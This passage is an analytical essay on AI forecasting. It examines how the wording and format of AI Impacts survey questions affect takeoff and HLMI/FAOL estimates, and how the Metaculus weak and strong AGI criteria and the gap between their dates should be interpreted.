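The speed-up question is closer to what the caption describes, because it measures time from HLMI. It doesn't include a five-year period, but its medians allow a rough estimate for one. A straight line from 20% at two years to 80% at thirty gives 26% at five years. Assuming the yearly chance stays as high as in the first two years gives 43%. Only an estimate near the top of this range would put the median respondent in the "about even" band, so the speed-up answers give the caption little support.

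Grace and colleagues are more careful when they summarize all three questions. They say that the median participant did not expect something like a rapid acceleration from an intelligence explosion but gave it "substantial credence". This fairly describes the 20% and 10% medians for two years. It fits the thirty-year results less well, since the median respondent thought a dramatic speed-up within thirty years was 80% likely. Small differences in such summaries matter because many people read them. Grace notes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the paper on the first survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

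### Why the two-year median is still 10%

Müller and Bostrom's overall median for superintelligence within two years of HLMI was 10%. AI Impacts changed both milestones and got 10% three times.

| | Starting milestone | End milestone | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Bostrom | Does most professions as well as a typical human | Greatly surpasses every human in most professions | 10% | 75% |
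| AI Impacts | Does every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Vastly more capable or vastly cheaper at all professions | 10% | 50–60% |

Most of the difference between the thirty-year medians comes from Müller and Bostrom's artificial general intelligence group. The medians of their other three groups were 50% to 60% for thirty years, the same range as in the AI Impacts surveys, and 5% or 10% for two years. So the new milestones seem to have made little difference to either answer among researchers without a special commitment to general AI.

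The changes may have cancelled out. The stricter starting milestone should raise the two-year answer because it starts takeoff later, when less is left to do. By the time a machine masters the last human task, other machines may have been far ahead of people at chess, translation and accountancy for decades. Requiring vast superiority in all professions instead of most should lower the answer, and letting a lower price count as superiority should raise it again. If someone expects AI to reach Müller and Bostrom's two milestones in 2035 and 2042, and AI Impacts' two in 2050 and 2057, both takeoffs last seven years and the person could give the same answers in both surveys. If they instead expect AI Impacts' milestones in 2050 and 2051, their answers should be very different. Neither survey shows which pattern respondents had in mind, and an exact cancellation across a whole field would be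 a coincidence.

A second possibility is that researchers' opinions about takeoff are simply stable. Between 2016 and 2023 AI improved enormously, and in 2023 the estimated date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved thirteen years earlier in a single round. The takeoff medians stayed where they were. There is nothing inconsistent in this, because someone can conclude that HLMI is closer without changing their mind about what happens afterwards. (It does imply that they now expect superintelligence earlier as well.)

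But this comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because Grace and colleagues calculated the two results differently. To estimate when HLMI will arrive, they fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so a change in anyone's answer can move the result. For takeoff, they took the median, which can stay the same while many people change their minds, especially when they answer in round numbers. Suppose that, out of 100 respondents, 36 answer less than 10%, 25 answer exactly 10% and 39 answer more. If ten of those who said 10% now say 60%, the mean rises by five points but the median is still 10%. All the two-year and thirty-year medians in the series are multiples of ten, which suggests that respondents favoured round numbers. The median could also hide random variation between samples. With 281 answers, the true median plausibly lies between the 44th and 56th percentiles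 of the answers, which could all be 10%.

Respondents may also have answered the gist of the question rather than its exact wording. A busy researcher who reads about machines becoming "vastly better" than people "within two years" might take the question to be whether there will be a very fast takeoff, consider that unlikely but possible, and write 10%. Such a person would give the same answer to Müller and Bostrom's wording. The modest thirty-year medians fit this explanation, since a literal reading of "vastly cheaper" would have pushed many answers towards 100%. Grace and colleagues suspect that respondents misunderstood another question in the 2023 survey, which asked how much slower AI progress would have been with half the funding, data or computing gains. More people than expected answered 0% or 100%.

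In every round, the median for a dramatic speed-up within two years was twice the median for superintelligence, although both questions broadly describe a very fast takeoff. Respondents therefore can't have ignored the wording altogether, and they seem to have distinguished faster technology from better machines. It is less clear that they distinguished "most" professions from "all" professions, or a typical human from human workers in general.

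AI Impacts has published its anonymised 2023 data, so anyone can count how many people answered exactly 10% and see how much the answers would have to shift before the median changed. The data can't show why the result matches Müller and Bostrom's, because the wording, the respondents and the year all differed between the two surveys. Isolating the effect of wording would require an experiment that randomly gives researchers from one sample one version or the other. Grace and colleagues ran this kind of experiment in 2023 on a question about AI safety research. They added one example to the definition shown to some respondents and found no significant difference between the two groups. They report no such test for the takeoff questions.

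## How much the wording moved answers about human-level AI

Answers to a takeoff question depend on what people think "human-level AI" means. The AI Impacts surveys offer some evidence of this because they asked randomly assigned groups of researchers when human-level AI would arrive, using different wording for each group. In 2023, one group's answers implied a 50% chance by 2047, and another's implied a 50% chance by 2116. Random assignment makes the groups similar, so most of the 69-year difference must come from the questions.

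### Supplying the probabilities or the years

Grace and colleagues asked every question about dates in two formats, and each respondent saw only one format throughout the survey. In the *fixed-probabilities* format, the survey supplies the probabilities and the respondent supplies the years. For example, a researcher asked how many years it will take until HLMI has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible might answer 5, 20 and 50. In the *fixed-years* format, the survey supplies the years, and the respondent gives the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

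If she has one consistent view, her answers in the first format largely determine her answers in the second. She has already given a 50% chance within twenty years, and a smooth curve fitted to her three answers gives about 24% within ten years and 81% within forty.

Her answers of 5, 20 and 50 are the real medians for the fixed-probabilities format in 2023. They come from the raw data, which Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed for AI Impacts. The researchers who got the fixed-years format gave much lower probabilities than hers imply:

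| Time from 2023 | Chance of HLMI implied by 5, 20 and 50 years | Median answer in the fixed-years format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 24% | 10% |
| 20 years | 50% | 30% |
| 40 years | 81% | 50% |

The 50% point is at twenty years in one format and forty in the other, the fixed-years format. Grace and colleagues' own estimates, which use fitted curves, show the same doubling, from 17 years to 34. The fixed-years format also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022, and it did so for narrower questions too. For retail salespeople, the median respondent in the fixed-years format gave a 50% chance of automation by 2043, while only about 15% of respondents in the other format put the 50% point in 2043 or later.

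Grace and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate, and they give the two equal weight. The answers may differ because asking for the year when HLMI has a 90% chance of existing suggests that it will come eventually. Someone who thinks it may never come has no natural answer to that question, but can easily answer 10% when asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years.

Grace and colleagues also drew a third estimate from the survey. Respondents said how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, and the researchers extrapolated from that, ignoring any acceleration. The median projection was 19 years. This is close to the fixed-probabilities result, but human-level performance in one area of AI should come sooner than human-level performance at every task.

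### From three answers to one date

To get a single date, Grace and colleagues first fit a curve to each person's three answers. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves often used for waiting times, with two adjustable numbers called shape and scale. If a respondent gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ for times *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, they choose the curve *F* that minimizes the sum of (*pᵢ* − *F*(*tᵢ*))². For the imagined researcher, a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years give 10%, 50% and 88% at 5, 20 and 50 years, almost exactly what she wrote.

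They then average the curves year by year. If three people's curves put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 80%, 40% and 0%, the average for 2040 is 40%. The headline date is the year when this average reaches 50%.

Averaging the years themselves would not work because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median time to a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, but the mean was 1,310 years.

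Adamczewski found several faults in the curve-fitting. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three answers, and a poor fit tends to match two of them and miss the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put that chance at 99.98%. He estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. But when he switched to curves that pass through all three points, the combined result hardly changed, presumably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

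Taking the median of the probabilities instead of the mean made more difference. The median is lower than the mean in early years. For example, if five people give probabilities of 0%, 0%, 1%, 20% and 59% for an early year, the mean is 16% and the median is 1%. In later years the median is higher, because a minority still answer close to zero and pull the mean down. Adamczewski uses the median in his own headline result, although he rates his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low".

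His other big change was to pool the answers about HLMI with those about full automation of labor (FAOL), giving the two questions equal weight:

| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The paper gives 2116 for the 50% chance of FAOL. Adamczewski's table has 2110, but his text also uses 2116.)

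Pooling the questions causes almost all of the shift in the 50% date from 2047 to 2073. Adamczewski says that when he keeps the questions separate, his method and the original one give very similar 50% dates. The faults in the statistics therefore affect the headline date much less than the choice of which question to report.

Pooling the answers to the two questions, which gives 2073, is a reasonable way to average out the effect of the wording if both questions are about the same event. Otherwise, 2073 is not a forecast of either event. Adamczewski argues for pooling partly because readers will remember one number whatever researchers publish. Of 20 articles he looked at that cited the 2023 survey, six gave only the date for HLMI, one gave both dates, and the rest gave neither. He also concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable".

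### A gap of decades between tasks and occupations

HLMI is about every *task*, while FAOL requires that, for every *occupation*, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The FAOL definition also tells respondents to ignore adoption. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL one. Portfolio gives the figures for the 2024 survey.

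| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In all four surveys, respondents predicted that full automation of labor (FAOL) would arrive decades later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). But if an occupation is a bundle of tasks, a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI.

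The gap also appears in the raw answers, so the curve-fitting did not create it. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median time to a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. In the fixed-years format, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that the median answer for FAOL was also very late in the first survey, at 100 years to a 50% chance.

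The exact size of the gap is less certain. People who got the fixed-years format for FAOL gave no probabilities for years after 2073, so their contribution to the 2116 date comes from extending their curves. Adamczewski also found that the fitted probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. The 2116 date therefore combines two very different groups of forecasts, and few respondents may have thought the chance by then was about even. The gap is also much smaller at lower probabilities. The forecast chance reached 10% in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for FAOL.

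### Testing the explanations

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possible causes. Their data allow a rough check of each.

Before the question about FAOL, respondents had to say when machines could take over the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They also had to name a job they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and estimate when that would happen. Someone who had just estimated 150 years for judges could not consistently put FAOL in 2050. Respondents to the HLMI question did not have to look for the hardest task.

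The answers about individual tasks suggest that many people who gave a date for HLMI did not think of the hardest tasks. The combined forecast for solving long-standing problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, was 27 years, but the forecast for HLMI was 24. A respondent could defend this by saying that most human workers can't solve those problems either. If the list of jobs caused the gap between the HLMI and FAOL answers, the FAOL answers may be better considered, because the people who gave them had just thought about a hard case.

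The HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, but the FAOL question didn't. A respondent who expected a war or a ban on AI could therefore give a later date for FAOL, even if she thought the two milestones were the same event.

In the fixed-years format, respondents gave a mean chance of 18.3% for HLMI within ten years and 6.0% for FAOL. If disruption explained the whole difference, they would on average have to see at least a 67% chance of a disruption that blocks the milestone within a decade (1 − 6.0/18.3). The same calculation gives 65% for the twenty-year answers (34.7% and 12.3%), so nearly all of the danger would have to fall in the first ten years. It is hard to believe that AI researchers thought this in 2023, so disruption can explain at most a small part of the gap.

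**Physical work.** Respondents might think of a "task" as something done at a computer and an "occupation" as including manual work. They would then not expect FAOL until robots can lay bricks and fit pipes.

Manual trades did not dominate the jobs that respondents named as the last to become automatable, as they should have if robotics explained the late forecasts for FAOL. The largest categories were computer and mathematical jobs (91 answers), science (77), healthcare practitioners and technicians (56), management (49), and arts and media (39). Of these, only healthcare involves much manual work. Computer scientists may find it hard to imagine a machine doing their own job, but then that belief, not robotics, would explain the late forecasts. The combined forecast for a machine that can wire a new house was 17 years, sooner than for HLMI.

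"Full automation of labor" (FAOL) sounds like a world in which nobody has a job, so respondents may have estimated when that would happen, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes this mistake when it describes the FAOL estimate as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which contradicts the definition.

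This would explain the whole gap, though, only if respondents expected employers to wait about seven decades before using machines that are both better and cheaper than their staff. Laws and professional bodies might protect some jobs for that long, so the explanation could account for some respondents' late dates, but it is less convincing for the typical respondent.

**A narrow idea of a task.** Grace and colleagues also call the relationship between tasks and occupations "debatable". A machine might draw up a hospital's rota, order its supplies and answer its complaints when told to, but be unable to run the hospital, because nobody can specify in advance everything that needs doing. Deciding what needs doing is itself a task if "every task" is taken literally. But a respondent who thinks of tasks as short, well-defined pieces of work would expect HLMI long before FAOL without contradicting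 themselves.

The list of jobs and the narrow idea of a task look like the strongest explanations. They may work together, since a list of jobs draws attention to whatever a list of tasks leaves out.

### What a new experiment could separate

The existing comparison changed several things at once. A new survey could vary them independently by giving each respondent a random combination of five choices:

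- the word "task" or "occupation"
- the questions about specific jobs, or no such questions
- the assumption of no disruption, or no such assumption
- a sentence saying that physical work counts, or no such sentence
- an example of a job that machines could do but people still do, with a note that it counts as automatable, or no such example

Five two-way choices make 32 versions. If the 2,488 people who answered one of the two questions in 2023 were split evenly among them, each version would get only about 78 answers. Each comparison would still have about 1,244 people on each side, because every answer helps to test every choice.

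The job questions and the disruption assumption are the easiest to test, because a survey can include them or leave them out. Physical work and adoption are harder to test, because they concern what respondents have in mind. If the clarifying sentence doesn't change the dates, respondents may have already understood the question correctly, or they may not have read the sentence. A follow-up question about what they had counted would help distinguish these explanations. If "task" and "occupation" still gave different dates when everything else was the same, the words themselves would be the cause.

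An easier check would be to ask some people both questions, count how many put FAOL decades after HLMI, and ask those people why.

### Wording and very small probabilities

Some changes in wording have had little effect on these researchers' answers. In 2023, random groups each got one of three questions about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. One asked about AI advances in general, one about humans being unable to control advanced AI, and one about the next hundred years. AI Impacts reports a median of 5% or 10% for each. The loss-of-control version got an answer of at least 10% from 51% of respondents, compared with 47% for the general version, even though the general version includes every outcome covered by the loss-of-control version. With these sample sizes, the difference could be chance.

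Members of the public can be far more sensitive. When Karger and colleagues (2023) gave them example odds, their estimates of existential risk from AI shifted by almost a factor of a million. AI Impacts' FAQ discusses the underlying worry that people with little practice with probabilities may write 5% when they mean something like 0.01%, or far less.

AI researchers might not shift as much. Most of them work with probabilities, and few would treat 5% as meaning "almost never". Karger and colleagues also asked AI experts the extinction question, and the experts' median answer was 3%, according to Grace and colleagues. That is close to the 5% in AI Impacts' much larger sample, which suggests that experts' answers are fairly stable across studies. But this agreement doesn't show how example odds would affect their answers, because experts in both studies could be rounding a tiny chance up to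 a few percent.

For takeoff, the problem would mostly affect the two-year window. The median answer for superintelligence within two years of HLMI was 10%, but many respondents could have meant "very unlikely" and would have written 0.1% if an example had reminded them that such answers were possible. The problem can't explain the thirty-year medians of 60% and 80%, which are too high to mean "very unlikely".

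### What this means for the takeoff answers

These comparisons varied the wording of questions about dates and extinction, not about takeoff, so any conclusion about takeoff wording is an inference.

The gap between tasks and occupations matters most here, because AI Impacts' superintelligence question asks how likely it is that a milestone about professions will follow HLMI, which is about tasks, within two years and within thirty. Someone who expected decades to pass between the last task and the last occupation would have to answer close to 0% for two years, and would probably give a low figure for thirty.

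The actual answers were higher than that. In the fixed-years format, the median chance of HLMI within twenty years was 30%, and the median chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI was 60%. Multiplying these, as with Müller and Bostrom's medians, implies at least an 18% chance of superintelligence within fifty years (0.3 × 0.6). If machines were vastly better than people at every profession, every occupation would presumably be automatable. The chance of FAOL within fifty years should therefore be at least as high, but the median answer was 10%.

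Multiplying medians from different groups is a rough method, but respondents to the takeoff question seem to have assumed a shorter wait for full automation than researchers gave when asked for its date. The gap between HLMI and FAOL is therefore less likely to reflect a settled belief that occupations will remain unautomated for decades after HLMI. This also suggests that many respondents to the takeoff question pictured HLMI as a machine that could already do most jobs, or soon would.

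Others may have pictured something much weaker, which could change their answers a great deal. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters gave the probability that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong track records, was 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. The stated condition had changed, so the forecasters were right to change their answers. In the AI Impacts surveys the stated condition is the same for everyone, but respondents who imagine different machines when they read "HLMI" are in effect answering under different conditions, and the published median combines their answers.

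The takeoff questions use fixed windows of two and thirty years, a format that roughly doubled the estimated time to a 50% chance of HLMI. If the format has the same effect on takeoff answers, respondents asked "how many years after HLMI until superintelligence has a 50% chance of existing?" would predict a considerably faster takeoff than the published medians suggest. AI Impacts could test this by giving half the respondents in its next survey that version of the question.

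## Metaculus's weak and strong AGI questions and the gap between them

In surveys like AI Impacts', each respondent has to imagine what human-level AI would be like. Two Metaculus questions are more specific because they list tests that a system must pass. One is about the date of the first "weakly general" AI system (weak AGI), and the other is about the date of the first general one (strong AGI). In October 2026, Metaculus counted about 1,800 forecasters on the weak question and 1,900 on the strong one. Neither question is about takeoff, but people often treat the gap between the two predicted dates as a forecast of takeoff speed.

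### The two lists of tests

Anthony (2020), a Metaculus user, wrote the weak question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* The text in Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), which is the same question under a shorter title, requires one system to do four things:

- pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize", an award in a yearly contest for chatbots
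- score at least 90% on "a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge", in which the system works out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions exam, working from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

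Anthony called these tests "easily completable by a typical college-educated human". That is generous, since three quarters of students score below the 75th percentile.

The strong question dates from August 2020, and its tests need only be "completable by at least some humans". In the wording of February 2026, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* requires one system to:

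- pass a "2-hour, adversarial Turing test", with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to unmask the machine
- "satisfactorily assemble" a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people
- average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects
- solve at least 90% of the "interview-level" programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each

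Both questions require a "unified" system, which must not "simply be cobbled together as a set of sub-systems". A chatbot wired to a separate game-playing program would fail. The system must be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for instance, or describe its progress while it plays. But the rule doesn't forbid special training, so a developer could train a single model on all four of the weak question's tests.

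Metaculus has loosened both lists of requirements. The weak question used to disqualify any system with ten or more SAT exams in its training data. Developers rarely publish what they train on. A trader on Manifold guessed that every current language model had seen SAT questions and that nobody would remove them to satisfy Metaculus. Under that clause, even a system that excelled at mathematics could have failed indefinitely.

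The strong question used to require at least 75% in every MMLU subject as well as the 90% average. *Forecasting AGI* (Ånestrand, 2025) still quoted this rule in February 2025, but the rule was gone a year later. With a minimum for every subject, one bad answer key can delay the question's resolution. If 30% of the official answers in one subject were wrong, a perfect expert would score about 70% and fail. It is unclear whether Metaculus dropped the rule for this reason. Manifold's copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, is meant to use "the same criteria" as Metaculus but still includes the 75% rule, so traders have to guess which version counts.

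### What AI had passed by late 2026

| Test | Has AI passed? | Has anyone run the test as written? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak: Loebner-type Turing test | Disputed | No known run, and the contest no longer exists |
| Weak: Winograd schemas | Probably | The usual claim cites the original challenge, not a robust version |
| Weak: SAT mathematics | Probably | Similar tests, at least |
| Weak: *Montezuma's Revenge* | No known pass | No known complete run by a general system |
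| Strong: two-hour Turing test | No known pass | No known run |
| Strong: model car | No known pass | No known run |
| Strong: MMLU | Probably | Yes, though not for every leading model |
| Strong: APPS | Unknown | Few results for leading models |

The "probably" for the Winograd and SAT tests is based partly on a post by Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Mollick wrote in February 2026 that AI had met three of the four weak criteria by proxy. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

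This is weaker than it sounds, because it combines results from three systems and the question requires a single system. GPT-3's result was also on the original Winograd Schema Challenge, whereas the question calls for a harder version. Blockchain.News misstates the SAT standard as a score of 75% rather than the 75th percentile, although the 90th percentile it reports for GPT-4 would easily meet the actual standard. Newer models are much better than any of the three, so one of them could very likely pass both written tests, but this is an inference from general progress.

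The Turing test is harder to judge. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a LessWrong post from May 2023, reconstructs how the contest worked. Four judges each questioned every chatbot for 25 minutes while also talking to a human, and a chatbot needed to fool half of the judges to win silver. The organisers changed the format drastically in 2019, apparently dropping the judges, and then ended the contest without any AI having won silver.

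Under these rules, a chatbot that the judges can't tell from a human would win silver 69% of the time, because each of the four judges has a 50% chance of guessing wrong and the chance that at least two do so is 11/16. A chatbot that fools each judge only a quarter of the time would still win silver in 26% of contests. The weak question requires a system to pass "reliably", which is hard to define for a test that even a chatbot indistinguishable from a human would fail nearly a third of the time.

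Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) opened about two years after the last contest, closed a month later, and resolved as Ambiguous. By then five people had forecast it, with a median date of July 2031. The weak AGI question still refers to the same medal, and Metaculus administrators have explained in a comment that they take it to mean an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. Under that reading, Mollick's claim about GPT-4.5 depends on how closely the test the model passed resembled 100 minutes of expert questioning.

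There is no such claim to assess for the longer test in the strong question. A separate Metaculus question about a similar test, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test* (2022), was still open in October 2025, with a forecast of May 2029.

*Montezuma's Revenge* is a platform game in which a badly timed jump kills the player. General models have made progress on slower games. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps. Players can take as long as they like over each move in that game, so finishing it shows persistence more than quick reactions. It is also unclear whether a language model that has read walkthroughs of *Montezuma's Revenge* would be learning the game "based on just visual inputs", as the criterion requires.

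On the strong list, the MMLU requirement of 90% was nearly met by early 2025, when Ånestrand reported 88.7% for GPT-4o. Later models have presumably reached it. For APPS, he found only GPT-4's score of 22% and guessed that OpenAI's o3 would get more than 50%. Developers had moved on to other coding benchmarks. A leading model in 2026 might well score 90% on APPS, but it might lose points to faulty test cases that nobody has a reason to fix.

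### Who would bother to run the tests?

An AI lab has little to gain from teaching its best model a 1980s Atari game or hiring judges for a defunct contest. Forecasters therefore have to predict both when AI could pass the tests and when somebody will demonstrate that it can.

Either Metaculus question can resolve on a "confident credible statement by its developers" that a system meets the criteria, without any public test. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the weak question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. Manifold's copy of the strong question can resolve through this kind of vote alone, so three people could settle it before any system has assembled the model car that the criteria require.

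The date is also open to interpretation. The weak question resolves to the first day on which the system "and its capabilities" are "publicly described". If a company releases a model in 2026 and a hobbyist gets it through all 24 rooms in 2028, the answer could be 2026, when the company described the model, or 2028, when someone first described its skill at the game. This may explain why Metaculus's October 2026 forecast put a quarter of the probability on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some forecasters may have thought that a qualifying system had already appeared and would be formally confirmed later. Others may not have updated an old forecast.

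Forecasters disagree about how literally to take the list. In *Is weakly general AI already possible*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter thought it would be "amusing if a text-based system failed on the technicality" of the Atari game. In *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a tester of OpenAI's web-browsing agent considers the question "resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 and DeepMind's game-playing system Agent57 appeared, and says it remains open because of *Montezuma's Revenge*.

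Traders in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* had the same argument. One bet No because of the Atari game and the "unified system" rule. Another claimed that AI had met everything except the Turing test and unification, and someone replied that *Montezuma's Revenge* "is not solved to this degree". The market's creator had decided to follow the consensus of industry experts and common sense instead of the strict list. A trader asked whether the market could resolve Yes if nobody had attempted the Loebner test. The creator said it could, if he and most experts thought the system qualified. He added that he personally expected to see weak AGI but was betting No because he doubted that the experts would recognise it.

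Under a literal reading, forecasters don't have to guess which tests a judge would waive. But the date then depends on a test that few people care about, and the result can depend on how a machine behaves in conversation. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* quotes the creator of Mitsuku, a winning chatbot, as saying that knowing the exact population of Norway would give a machine away. A Turing test judge could also ask for instructions to make a chemical weapon, and a polite refusal would suggest a machine. To pass, a system would have to hide its knowledge and its rules, and developers may never want to build one that does.

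Reading the criteria literally can also make a question resolve earlier. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak* will resolve Yes if its creator finds it absurd to call the system that settles the Metaculus question AGI. Its price implied a 76% chance. Very few people had traded in it, so the number means little, but the worry is reasonable because all four strong tests are short. A system might pass them and still be unable to run a company or finish a research project.

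The published median doesn't show how many forecasters follow the spirit of the weak question and how many follow its letter. If the first group answers 2026 and the second answers 2030, the median will depend mostly on which group is larger.

### How the gap has moved

The gap attracts people interested in takeoff because weak AGI looks like a starting milestone and strong AGI like an end milestone. Both forecasts are on one site and change daily, so anyone can get a current estimate without running a survey.

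Strong AGI is a modest end point, though. Some humans can pass each of its tests, so the gap covers progress within the human range and stops before superintelligence. The strong question also doesn't include all the weak question's tests. A system could build the car and pass the other three strong tests but still fail in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Under a literal reading, strong AGI could therefore come first, which would make the gap negative.

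The gap between the median dates was about 63 months in August 2025. It then widened slightly and has since narrowed a great deal:

| Forecast made in | Weak AGI | Strong AGI | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | June 2033 | 67 months |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 56 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 50 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 38 months |

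The gap in the last column narrowed in two different ways. Between November 2025 and July 2026 it fell by 17 months, slightly more than half of that because the weak date moved nine months later. Between July and October both dates moved earlier, the weak one by about a year and the strong one by almost two. The last column alone therefore doesn't show that forecasters steadily came to expect a faster takeoff.

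The first of these movements need not reflect a new opinion about takeoff. Suppose forecasters think weak AGI is equally likely to arrive in each year from 2026 to 2029, which puts the median at the end of 2027. If 2026 passes without it, the median moves to the middle of 2028. The strong AGI date is further off and may hardly change, so the gap shrinks by up to six months, although forecasters have learned only that weak AGI did not arrive in 2026. Forecasters may also have realised that nobody was in a hurry to run the Atari test. Both explanations are guesses, since Metaculus doesn't collect reasons from everyone who updates.

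The fall after July could reflect AI progress that summer or a change in who was forecasting. According to Metaculus, the weak question had 565 comments in late October 2025, 617 in June 2026 and 682 by October 2026. It gained 52 comments in the first eight months and 65 in the next four, so it was attracting more attention. New forecasters could have moved the median even if the existing ones had not changed their forecasts.

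Over a longer period, both dates have moved by more than the gap itself. The Decoder, a technology news site, once reported that the weak date had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. January 2026 has passed without a resolution. The strong date was April 2030 in February 2025, July 2032 that August and June 2033 by that autumn. A year later, it was back in 2030. Because each date can move by three years within months, a one-year change in the gap is weak evidence for any conclusion.

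### Why the median dates can't simply be subtracted

Subtracting medians is as misleading here as it was with the 2009 conference poll, and it can mislead even when the dates come from a single forecaster. Suppose she considers three possible worlds equally likely:

| | Weak AGI | Strong AGI | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World A | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years |
| World B | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |
| World C | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year |
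| Median | 2030 | 2037 | 1 year |

The forecaster's median dates are seven years apart, but her median gap is one year. She thinks a fast transition is twice as likely as a slow one, yet a reader who saw only her two median dates would think she expects a slow one.

Averages don't have this problem. The average dates in the table are four years apart, and the average gap is also four years. But remote dates can distort an average, as they did in the AI Impacts surveys. Metaculus reported that in August 2025 the strong forecast put 1.4% of its probability after 2199. Even if all of that probability fell in 2200, the average date would be more than two years later than if it had fallen at the median.

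The forecasts from October 2026 show how much depends on which dates go together. Metaculus gave these quartiles, meaning the dates with 25%, 50% and 75% of the probability before them:

| | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak AGI | September 2026 | September 2027 | November 2029 |
| Strong AGI | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |
| Difference | 18 months | 38 months | 83 months |

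The median gap would be 38 months if an early weak AGI always meant a correspondingly early strong AGI and the gap grew as the dates got later. The forecast would then also imply that a later weak AGI leads to a slower transition. But a forecaster could believe the opposite, for example because a late start would leave more computing power available for the last steps. The same two rows of dates fit both beliefs, because Metaculus collects the two forecasts separately and partly from different people. To learn the gap, a platform has to ask each forecaster for it directly, as a few other Metaculus questions do.

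### Waiting for a robot

The strong list includes a physical task and the weak list doesn't, so a forecast of the gap is partly a forecast about robots. Strong AGI arrives only when a single system has passed all four tests, so the slowest test sets the date. For example, if weak AGI arrives in 2027, a system passes the Turing test, MMLU and APPS in 2028, and a robot first builds the Ferrari in 2031, the gap is four years, and the robot task alone accounts for the last three.

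A 1:8 scale model has many small parts, and assembling it takes fingers that can hold a screw without dropping it. Progress on robotic hands depends on motors, touch sensors and factories as well as intelligence. In early 2025, Ånestrand thought that robotics and APPS were the two tests in the strong question furthest from being met, and that coding was improving very fast while robotics lagged behind.

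The criterion says that the system should be able to build the car "when equipped with appropriate actuators". One could read this as assuming the hardware exists and testing only the software that controls it. A demonstration would still require suitable robotic hands, but developers could perhaps claim the ability for a system that had never physically assembled anything.

Control software has improved. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes a test in which Anthropic, the company he co-founded, had its models operate a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do any of the tasks alone, and people working with its help needed 181 minutes for the whole set. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 completed all but one by itself in under ten minutes. The task it failed, repositioning a ball, is much easier than fitting a steering wheel to a model car. If general models keep improving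 at this rate, the robotics test may depend on AI progress more than its critics assume, which would make the gap a better guide to takeoff. But a four-legged robot has no fingers, so Anthropic's test is weak evidence of when a robot could do the assembly.

No published forecast separates the wait for hardware from the rest of the gap. Metaculus could do so by asking when AI will meet all the strong AGI criteria except the car requirement. In the example above, that date would be 2028, and the gap would fall from four years to one, though AI would be improving just as fast.

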